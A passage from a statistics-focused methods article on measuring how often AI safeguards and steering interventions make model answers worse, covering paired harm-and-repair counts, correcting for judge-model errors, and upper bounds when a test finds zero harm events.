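Testers can use McNemar's 1947 test to check whether the numbers of harm events and repairs differ by more than chance. The test counts only prompts on which the two arms disagree. If the intervention has no average effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to show a harm event or a repair, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the runs produce 15 harm events and 5 repairs. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is about 2%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

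The test can detect small losses. Kübler and colleagues used this one-sided version on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, but an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about 2 times in 100,000. Their figures imply that roughly 1,240 answers got worse and 1,040 got better. About 4.9% of all answers got worse, six times the net loss.

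McNemar's test concerns only the net loss. The compressed model that broke 34 answers and fixed 34 gets a p-value of 1, which means no evidence of a net change. A result of "no significant difference" on this test gives a company some support for saying that its safeguard didn't lower the average, but none for saying that it made no answers worse. Noise flips also weaken the test. Adding 100 of them, evenly split, to the 15 harm events and 5 repairs raises the probability from about 2% to about 20%.

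Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change, since they use compute and add almost no signal. They ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times at a higher temperature and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Dropping these makes sense for detecting a fall in average accuracy, but it is a poor idea for counting harm, because a prompt that the bare model always answers well and the steered model answers badly is about the clearest case of harm a tester could find.

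### When several answers count as one case

Some tests give each arm several attempts at a problem, which changes what the four cells mean. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had a larger model, Qwen3-8B, take over from a very small one for single tokens where the two models' predictions strongly disagreed. The larger model wrote about 13% of the tokens. The intervention was meant to improve mathematics rather than safety, but the paper counts changes in both directions, which few papers do. Across 400 problems from six benchmarks, the intervention turned 152 failures into successes and 3 successes into failures. Readers can calculate the other two cells from the published success rates.

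| | Solved with the intervention | Not solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 185 | 3 |
| Not solved without it | 152 | 60 |

An imbalance of 152 to 3 is very unlikely to be noise. However, Shen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of eight sampled answers was correct. If the small model got a problem right eight times out of eight alone but only once out of eight with help, the problem would appear in the top left cell as unharmed, even though a user who asks once would be much less likely to get a correct answer with help.

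Another result in the same paper suggests this can matter. With a somewhat larger base model and a lighter intervention, the share of grade-school maths problems with at least one correct answer in eight rose from 93% to 97%, but the share of single answers that were correct on the same problems fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. By Kallus's lower limit, at least 3.4% of single answers must have got worse. The figure of 3 in 400 is therefore good evidence that the intervention rarely removed the model's ability to solve a problem, but much weaker evidence that it rarely made a correct answer wrong.

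### Joint and conditional harm rates

A harm count needs a denominator. The joint harm rate divides harm events by all the cases tested and describes the risk across all users. The conditional harm rate divides them by the cases in which the intervention acted and describes the risk when it acts. If a classifier acts on 100 of 10,000 requests and makes 20 answers worse, the joint rate is 0.2% and the conditional rate is 20%. For a steering method that is always on, the two rates are equal. A developer can lower the joint rate by making the intervention act less often, even if it remains just as harmful when it acts, so anyone who sets a limit on harm has to specify which rate it covers.

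A medical system in Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) shows how far the figures can diverge. SingProbe-Med monitors the internal activity of a 100-billion-parameter medical model as it writes. When that activity suggests a medical error is coming, the system turns on a form of contrastive decoding that steers the model away from the choices of a copy trained to make such errors. Ant Group ran the same prompts with and without the system and labelled each answer as erroneous, safe or uncertain. One version of the intervention continued until the system turned it off, and the other lasted at most 64 tokens.

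| | Full intervention | 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous answers that became safe or uncertain | 25.03% | 24.30% |
| Erroneous answers that became safe | 12.58% | 11.72% |
| Safe answers that became erroneous or uncertain | 1.84% | 2.53% |
| The same, among safe answers on which the intervention acted | 6.78% | 9.32% |

Subtracting the 1.84% from the 25.03% would be meaningless because they have different denominators. The 25.03% is a share of the answers that were erroneous without the intervention, and the 1.84% is a share of those that were safe without it. Whether repairs outnumber harm events depends on how common errors were without the intervention, as in the formula of Vasudev and colleagues.

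The joint and conditional rates also depend on it. Dividing the overall rates by the rates among answers the intervention acted on implies that it acted on about 83% of erroneous answers and 27% of safe ones. The next table applies the full intervention's rates to 1,000 answers and assumes that every non-erroneous answer is safe.

| | 50 of 1,000 erroneous | 300 of 1,000 erroneous |
|---|---|---|
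| Errors that become safe or uncertain | 13 | 75 |
| Errors that become safe | 6 | 38 |
| Safe answers made worse | 17 | 13 |
| Joint harm rate | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Conditional harm rate | 5.8% | 2.9% |

The intervention repairs far more answers than it spoils when there are many errors to correct, but spoils slightly more than it repairs when there are few. Even then, correcting one drug dose may well outweigh making several safe answers uncertain. The actual rates would probably differ between groups of patients, so a hospital would need to measure them on its own questions.

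The trigger seems to prevent a good deal of harm. When Ant Group applied the decoding method to every answer, the model's score on competition mathematics fell from 66.67 to 60.00. With the trigger, the method never acted on those problems and the score didn't change.

The effect of the 64-token limit is less clear. The figures support Ant Group's conclusion that the shorter intervention keeps most of the benefit, but that version also applied a stronger correction. Either change could explain why it worsened a larger number of safe answers. Some of the harm in both versions may also be due to chance, since the model samples new tokens whenever the intervention is active. Restarting the unmodified model several times from the point where the intervention began would show how often answers get worse by chance.

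## Label the outcomes and allow for judge errors

The four-cell table is only as accurate as its labels. If the judge misses bad answers, the intervention looks safer than it is, and if it rejects good ones, the table includes harm that never happened. To measure and correct for both kinds of error, a tester needs a sample of answers that people have labelled.

### What each kind of judge misses

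Fixed rules work well where the right answer is known, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, but are less reliable on free text. To count refusals, for example, testers often search for phrases such as "I cannot help". *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared a rule of this kind with a judge model on 28,400 responses to harmless requests. The rule labeled 34.4% as refusals and the judge labeled 46.3%. Some of the gap may be the judge's mistakes, but the rule misses any refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, and steering may well change how a model words its refusals.

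Guard models are trained to spot harmful text, and their verdicts can depend on style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them unsafe, and had another model rewrite them in the style of a story. People gave the rewritten answers the same labels as the originals. A widely used guard model from the HarmBench test suite missed 12% of the unsafe originals and 36% of the unsafe stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard missed no more unsafe answers after the rewrite, but it wrongly flagged more safe ones. The samples are small, so a single answer changes a rate by two percentage points. Still, an intervention that made a model write in a more literary style could appear to make it safer.

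General-purpose models can follow a detailed rubric, but they have their own faults as judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a bias towards long answers and a preference for the judge's own writing. General-purpose models can also mistake a dangerous topic for dangerous content. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models towards refusing harmful spoken requests. People then labelled 500 steered and unsteered answers without knowing which were steered.

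| | Judge said safe | Judge said unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 271 | 43 |
| People said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge caught nearly all the unsafe answers but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. Steering towards refusal probably produces more answers like these, so most of the false alarms would be in the steered arm, and a tester would count them as harm events. Lin and colleagues conclude that the judge understates their method's benefit, which is plausible, but the table doesn't report the two arms separately.

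Judges' accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit material such as violence. This is a problem for a harm test because bad advice about money or health is among the harms that matter most.

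People are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but their labels depend on the instructions they are given. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply with a harmful request, even if the advice wouldn't work. That rule makes sense in a study of jailbreaks, but it would not catch a wrong dose in a well-meant answer, and a labeller without medical training might miss the error anyway.

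Any of these judges can score garbled text as safe, so a rubric needs a separate label for it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a "corrupted" label, and its judge model matched human labels 94% of the time.

### How judge errors distort the count

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real harm events that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of unharmed cases that it flags by mistake (a different thing from a safety classifier's false positives, which are harmless requests that the product blocks). If the true harm rate is *θ*, the judge flags a share

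$$r=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)$$

of all cases.

If a judge misses some harms, a result with no flags is weaker evidence that harms are rare. Suppose the judge flags none of 100 independent cases. At 95% confidence, the flag rate *r* could be as high as 2.95%. If the judge raises no false alarms, then *r* = *sθ*, where *s* is the judge's sensitivity and *θ* is the harm rate, so the harm rate could be as high as 2.95% divided by *s*. For a judge that detects 60% of harms, this upper bound is about 4.9%. The sensitivity is usually an estimate too. If the 60% came from a test in which the judge caught 30 of 50 known harms, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the bound to 6.4%.

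False positives, by contrast, inflate the measured harm rate. If there is no harm, the measured rate *r* equals the false-positive rate *f*, so a judge with a false-positive rate of 2% reports 20 harm events in 1,000 unharmed cases. A developer who believed that count might abandon a harmless safeguard.

The two errors can also cancel in the total and leave a count that looks right. The earlier invented test had 1,000 prompts, with 850 good pairs, 50 harm events, 80 repairs and 20 pairs in which both answers were bad. If the judge labels each answer separately, catches 60% of bad answers and rejects 2% of good ones, and its errors are independent, it would report 51 or 52 harm events, but only about 29 would be real. About 17 would come from pairs in which both answers were good. Another five would come from pairs in which both were bad, because the judge missed the bad answer given without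 the intervention and caught the one given with it.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

If a judge with *s* = 60% and *f* = 2% flags 25 of 1,000 pairs, the estimated harm rate is 0.005/0.58, or about 0.9%, which is eight or nine harm events. The judge caught about five of them, and its other 20 flags were false.

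Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to judge models and added a confidence interval that allows for chance in the human-labelled sample as well as in the test. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^{\,2}\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

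where *n* is the number of test cases, and people have labelled *m*₀ unharmed and *m*₁ harmed cases to measure the judge. In simulations with 200 labelled cases, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never did.

In the example with 25 flags, labelling 500 unharmed cases and 50 harmed ones would give an interval from zero to about 3.7%. Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so labelling more unharmed cases would narrow it most. When a test produces no flags, sensitivity matters far more.

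A company may only want to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. It sets the pass mark by calculating the share of cases the judge would flag if the harm rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracting a margin for chance. For a limit of 1%, the judge above would flag 2.58% of cases. With 10,000 test cases and the same 550 human labels, the pass mark after subtracting the margin is about 1.5%. Even a harmless intervention would fail, because the judge would still flag about 2% of its answers. With 5,000 labelled unharmed cases instead of 500, the pass mark would be about 2.15%, which a harmless intervention could meet.

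Prediction-powered inference is a more precise alternative. People label a random sample of the test cases, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall flag rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it gives narrower confidence intervals than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled cases and the test cases come from the same source. But Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased when harm is more common in one set than in the other. Rogan-Gladen avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. It is therefore the safer default for testers who study rare harms, because they usually have to add extra harmful cases to the labelled sample.

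When harm is rare, using human labels to estimate its rate directly can be more precise than using them to correct a judge's count. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when each approach is better. It implies that for a judge with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, direct human labelling is more precise whenever the harm rate is below about 6%.

### When the judge's error rates change

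The correction can increase the error if the judge is better at assessing one arm than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan-Gladen correction that assumed the same error rates for both models, the gap grew to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the formula divides by *s* − *f*, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

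A steered model and its unsteered original are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but steering often changes style, and style affects judges. People should therefore label answers from both arms, and the tester should report *s*, *f* and their difference for each arm, with intervals, much as Fiedler recommends for models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a more flexible approach that uses a single regression to estimate both the judge's biases and the effect under study.

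### A labelling procedure

The tester should finalize the rubric before anyone sees the answers. The rubric includes the exact prompt for any judge model, because changing the prompt may change the model's error rates.

Judges shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. The tester removes anything that identifies the arm, shuffles the answers and, if the judge sees them side by side, randomises which comes first. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is a good example. Two annotators scored 180 answers on a ten-point scale without knowing the model, the strength of the steering or the automatic score. They differed by three points or more on 17 answers, which one of the study's authors then settled under the same conditions. Blinding is never perfect, since an annotator may recognise steered text by a recurring phrase.

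The human-labelled sample must include enough harms to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If 1% of cases are harm events, a random sample of 200 will contain only about two. The tester can create more by running the intervention at excessive strength or by editing mistakes, such as a wrong dose, into good answers. These harms should be as subtle as the ones the test is meant to find, because obvious ones would make the judge look more sensitive than it is. If the judge misses none, 29 harms are enough to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 90%.

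Labelling only the answers that a judge has flagged isn't enough, because it can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 flagged answers and found only 1,437 harmful, so most of the flags were wrong.

Reports should give the full table of human and judge labels, as Lin and colleagues did. Their judge agreed with people on 90.8% of answers. Its Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. Even with this level of agreement, the judge would wrongly flag about 137 of every 1,000 safe answers.

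Finally, people should review every flagged pair. In the example with 25 flags, they would discard about 20 and keep five. The tester would then divide five by the judge's sensitivity of 60% to allow for missed harms, which gives about eight. The reviewers should also see some unflagged pairs, so that they can't assume every pair is suspect. Those extra pairs are unlikely to reveal the three or four missed harms, since a random 100 of the 975 unflagged pairs would contain none of them about 70% of the time.

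### What 50 human checks can establish

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) altered safety-related features inside three open models and tested whether the models still wrote fluently in several languages. Three judge models rated each response from 0 (broken) to 3 (fully fluent), and the majority rating became the label. The researchers verified these labels on 50 responses per language, but their description of this check doesn't include how often people agreed with the judges.

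A majority vote reduces false alarms much more than misses. If three judges each have 60% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, the majority has a false-positive rate of about 0.1% but a sensitivity of only 65%. If the same style misleads all three, the vote helps even less.

If people agreed with the judges on all 50 responses, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The sample would also contain few damaged responses. In one German test, the judges rated 92% of responses fully fluent, so a random 50 would include about four that were not. A judge that caught all four might still have a sensitivity of only 47%. Fifty checks could not show that an intervention almost never damages text, but they are probably enough to support the paper's largest contrast, in which 98% of one model's responses and only 64% of another's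 were fully fluent after the same kind of change.

The fluency judges also saw the response without the question. Much of the output from the model with 64% had switched from Vietnamese to Chinese, and a well-written Chinese reply could still have earned a 3. Upadhyaya and Sikdar caught the switch because they measured language separately.

They checked the judges' harm labels more thoroughly, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language, and found about 94% agreement on average. Even with that agreement, judges can miss a large share of the harmful responses when harm is uncommon. After one intervention, the judges labelled 8.2% of the Hindi responses harmful, down from 27.2%. If 6% of the "harmful" labels and 6% of the "harmless" ones were wrong, the true figures would be about 13% and 30%. The intervention would still have more than halved the harmful responses, but the judges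 would have caught only 58% of those that remained. The judges were also told to count incoherent answers as safe, so some of the apparent improvement could come from the intervention making answers incoherent.

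## Interpret a count of zero harm events

A company that finds no harm events in a test of its safeguard can rule out high harm rates, since a safeguard that often spoiled answers would probably have spoiled at least one during the test. It can't conclude that the safeguard never does harm. The lowest rate it can rule out depends mostly on the number of cases tested.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose an intervention makes an answer worse with probability *p*, independently from case to case. (Related cases, such as rewordings of one prompt, usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones.) Each case has a 1 − *p* chance of coming through unharmed, so the chance of no harm events in *n* cases is

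$$(1-p)^n$$

With 100 cases and a harm rate of 1%, this is about 37%, so a clean result would be unremarkable. At a rate of 3% it is just under 5%, and at 5% it is about 0.6%. The usual upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the approximation becomes 4.6/*n*.

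| Cases, none harmed | Upper bound, one-sided 95% | 3/*n* | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.2% |

If a safeguard's true harm rate were above 2.95%, fewer than 5% of 100-case tests would find no harm events. The chance that this particular safeguard's rate is below 2.95% also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

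The last column is higher because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper limit is the harm rate at which a clean result would have a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, which is about 3.7/*n*. When there are no events, the lower limit is zero and can't be wrong, so the interval is really a 97.5% upper bound. Someone who only wants to know how common the harm could be can use the one-sided bound, but should choose it before the run. Statistical software often gives the two-sided interval by default, so two people can report different bounds for the same clean test.

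No number of clean cases can show whether a safeguard causes any harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of interval to harmful model outputs and notes that the lower limit is zero when no harmful output appears in the sample. A tester would expect 100 clean cases out of 100 from a harmless safeguard, and also from one that spoils one answer in ten thousand.

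### Where the rule of three comes from

The approximation 3/*n* is called the rule of three. T. A. Louis described the problem in a statistics journal in 1981, but doctors mostly know the rule from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats an earlier example about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The lack of reactions is also weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the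 old agent would cause no reactions in a group of 167 patients about 78% of the time.

In the 1990s, keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some teams were reporting no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They collected well-known reports on the keyhole removal of appendixes and gallbladders. None of the reports described an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. By the rule, a bound of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice on the basis of single studies like these. They also warned against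 assuming that patients in a small series were necessarily in more danger, since its upper bound is high because it contains little information.

### Why the usual interval fails at zero

Many reports on language models calculate error bars from the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. If a share *p̂* of the *n* tested cases are harm events, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

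With no harm events, *p̂* is zero and so is the expression under the square root, so the interval runs from zero to zero however many cases the tester ran.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening with real results from a 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They then measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate, for different kinds of interval. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the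 observed results, also did badly.

The 2.5-point shortfall greatly understates the problem when harm is rare, because those true rates were spread evenly and only about one in a hundred would have been below 1%. If the true harm rate is 1% and each test has 100 cases, 37% of tests will contain no harm events. Each of those tests will produce an interval from zero to zero, which misses the true rate.

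### Wilson or exact?

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or one published by Edwin Wilson in 1927. The Wilson interval also relies on a normal approximation, but it considers each possible true rate in turn and uses the amount of chance variation that this rate would produce. It therefore doesn't collapse when the observed rate is zero. In that case its upper limit simplifies to

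$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already recommended it for small samples, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes it for AI agents that operate a computer, even with as few as three runs.

The main alternative is the exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution directly, and with no events its upper limit is the bound derived above. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. The count of harm events is a whole number, so the exact method usually can't have exactly 95% coverage and has more instead.

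The exact interval does better in two other studies. In simulations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that its coverage was almost always above 95%, though it was modestly wider. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95% but fell to 89% in the worst case, a sample of 11 with a true rate of 95%. Looney and McCracken (2012), in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, looked at samples with no events. Their example was a dentist's test of whether dental equipment interfered with an implanted nerve stimulator, which had no failures in 70 trials. Eight methods gave upper limits on the failure rate between 3.2% and 5.8%, with Wilson at 3.7% and the exact method at 4.2%. Looney and McCracken preferred the exact method, partly because it is easy to calculate and has a simple formula for the sample size.

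When a test finds no harm events, the exact bound seems the better choice. The complaint about excess width doesn't apply to the one-sided bound at zero, because a safeguard whose harm rate equals the bound would produce no harm events exactly 5% of the time. The one-sided Wilson bound is slightly too low. For 200 cases with no harm events, it is 1.33%, and a safeguard with that harm rate would produce the same result nearly 7% of the time. The two-sided upper limits hardly differ, at 1.88% for Wilson and 1.83% for the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues' advice makes more sense once a test has found several harm events.

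### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each harm rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the true rate is above *p* is then

$$(1-p)^{n+1}$$

This is the earlier formula with one extra clean case. Setting it to 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/(*n* + 1). For 200 clean cases, the Bayesian bound is 1.48% and the exact bound is 1.49%. The bounds are nearly the same, but a tester who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below 1.48%.

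The code that Bowyer and colleagues provide returns the middle 95% of the distribution, which can mislead when a test finds no harm. For 200 cases with no harm, this interval runs from about 0.013% to 1.82%. Its lower end is above zero because the method always cuts 2.5% off each end. When a test finds no harm, the tester should use the 95th percentile instead.

The uniform prior is often described as uninformative. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice of uninformative prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For 200 cases with no harm events, it gives an upper bound of just under 1%, about a third lower than the uniform prior's. The two bounds would nearly agree if there were many harm events. Winkler and colleagues argue that neither analysis can be called objective, since the choice of prior matters so much when the count is zero. They also point out that a uniform prior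 gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a contrast agent. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, still favour the uniform prior among the uninformative ones.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to use a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. They also tried priors with the same average but strengths equivalent to between 1 and 5,000 earlier patients, and the bound never rose above 0.4%.

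Much of this large reduction comes from the prior. The fitted distribution has a sharp peak near zero. It implies roughly a two-in-three chance, before anyone has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million. It's hard to see why a radiologist would believe that about a drug whose predecessor harmed 15 people in every 10,000. Two reasonable-sounding judgments about the average and the 95% point led to a much stronger claim about tiny risks.

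*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002) contains separate letters from Browne and Eddings about the paper by Winkler and colleagues, along with a reply. Browne suggested 3/(*n* + 1.7) for people who don't use priors. This is within about 1% of the exact bound for all but the smallest samples. He also complained that few non-statisticians know the exact formula, but his letter misprints it. Eddings noted that the exact bound can be interpreted without a prior. At any rate below the bound, a count of zero is at least one-twentieth as probable as it would be if the rate were zero. Winkler and colleagues replied that small samples make it more important to think about the prior, and objected to "the mindless, uncritical use of simple formulas or rules".

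Prior knowledge matters when interpreting a count of zero. An engineer who has tested the same steering method on five similar models already has some evidence about the sixth. But a company testing its own safeguard has an interest in choosing a favourable prior, and Bowyer and colleagues warn that the choice of prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. A sensible compromise is to publish the exact bound first, then any Bayesian result, along with the prior and the bound it gives without any data, so that readers can see how much the test itself lowered the bound.

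### An upper bound is not an estimate

Upper bounds can mislead when used to compare two options. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson, 2013) describes a hospital where 2 of about 500 feeding tubes had led to complications, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then had a radiologist check each tube's position, and the next 125 tubes caused no known complications. By the rule of three, the new risk could be as high as 2.4%. The new procedure looks six times as risky as the old one only because 2.4% is close to its worst case, while 0.4% is the best guess for the old procedure. Comparing the two figures penalises whichever option has been tested less.

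Quigley and colleagues suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5*n*) when there have been no events, and as the observed rate otherwise. The formula approximates an estimate that John Quigley and Matthew Revie had derived by minimizing the largest expected error. It puts the new procedure's risk at 0.32%, which would make the procedure slightly safer than the old one. In their other example, 1% of a country's sepsis cases ended in an avoidable death, and one hospital with a new protocol had none among 50 patients. For that hospital, the rule of three gives 6% and their formula gives 0.8%.

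Their objection is sound, but it is easy to read too much into the replacement. If the radiologist's checks had made no difference, the hospital would still have had about a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 tubes. The figure for the sepsis protocol is about the same. Neither record is much evidence of an improvement, even though the formula puts the new risk below the old one in both cases. A company comparing a new safeguard with an old one has the same problem, and should first calculate the chance of seeing no harm events in its test at the old harm rate. Better still, it can test both safeguards on the same prompts.

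Adding upper bounds together also gives a total bound that is too high. Suppose a company tests three independent safeguards on 200 prompts each and finds no harm from any of them. The upper bound on each safeguard's harm rate is 1.5%, so the three bounds add up to 4.5%. If each safeguard had a harm rate of 1.5%, the chance of finding no harm in all three tests would be about 1 in 8,000.

In some calculations, a high estimate of one rate isn't the cautious choice, because it makes another risk look smaller. James Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. She was the first to test positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Using the average of a distribution based on the data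 and expert opinion instead raised it to 5.3%.

Testers can make the same mistake with a judge model. Suppose a judge with 60% sensitivity flags 2% of cases, and people have checked it on 200 unharmed cases without finding a false positive. If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a harm rate of 3.3%. If the tester uses the upper bound of 1.5% instead, the estimated harm rate drops to 0.9%.

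### Zero harm events in 200 prompts

The company in the opening example found no harm events in 200 prompts. If the prompts were independent and the judge missed nothing, the joint harm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If the judge catches only 60% of harms, the rate could be as high as 2.5%.

At a rate of 1.5% per answer, more than half of the users who received 50 answers would get at least one that the steering had made worse, if harm were independent from one answer to the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study a similar gap between the risk from one attempt and the risk over many, in tests of whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks. In one example, an agent fails all ten trials of each step in a four-step task. These results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is below 1% over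 169 attempts at individual steps, if every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support this 1% limit over only 10 attempts.

The company may also want to make claims about particular kinds of harm. If no harm of any kind occurred, the 1.5% bound covers every kind at once. But suppose it had tracked ten kinds, found some of them and wanted one bound for all those that didn't appear. Each unseen kind is another chance to be wrong. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple version of the rule of three for this situation. With *M* kinds of event, the bound at 95% confidence is

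$$\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{n}$$

For ten kinds and 200 prompts, the bound is 2.6%. The paper also derives tighter bounds, and shows that the formula would be unreliable if one looked at the results first and then counted only the unseen kinds.

Finally, suppose the steering switches on only when a detector flags a prompt as suspicious, and it flagged 12 of the 200 prompts. Only those 12 count toward the conditional harm rate, because the other 188 answers were never steered.

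| Method (one-sided 95% upper bound) | 0 of 200 prompts | 0 of 12 steered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0% |
| Exact | 1.5% | 22.1% |
| Rule of three | 1.5% | 25.0% |
| Wilson | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.5% | 20.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.0% | 14.5% |

By the exact method, the steering could be spoiling up to 22% of the answers it affects. The choice of method matters more with so few cases, but every method except the normal approximation gives an upper bound of at least 14%.

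The joint bound of 1.5% also depends on how often the detector fired during the test, which was on 6% of prompts. It might fire on 30% of real requests, perhaps because customers ask about medicines more often than the testers did. A conditional rate of 22% would then mean that the steering spoils 6.6% of all answers.

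## Check whether the test runs support the claim

The 1.5% bound for 200 clean prompts holds if the 200 cases are independent and the company finished adjusting the safeguard before the test. Even then, it applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Real tests often don't meet one of these conditions, and the true bound can then be several times higher than the published one.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

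A safeguard that spoils the answer to a prompt once will probably spoil it again, so rerunning a prompt provides less information than running a new one. If a tester runs 10 prompts 10 times each and finds no harm events, treating the 100 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 3% on the harm rate, which is probably too low.

The correlation *r* between two runs of the same prompt measures how much less. At *r* = 0 the runs are independent, and at *r* = 1 every run of a prompt has the same outcome. If a single run has variance *v*, the average of *m* runs has variance

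$$\frac{v}{m}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)$$

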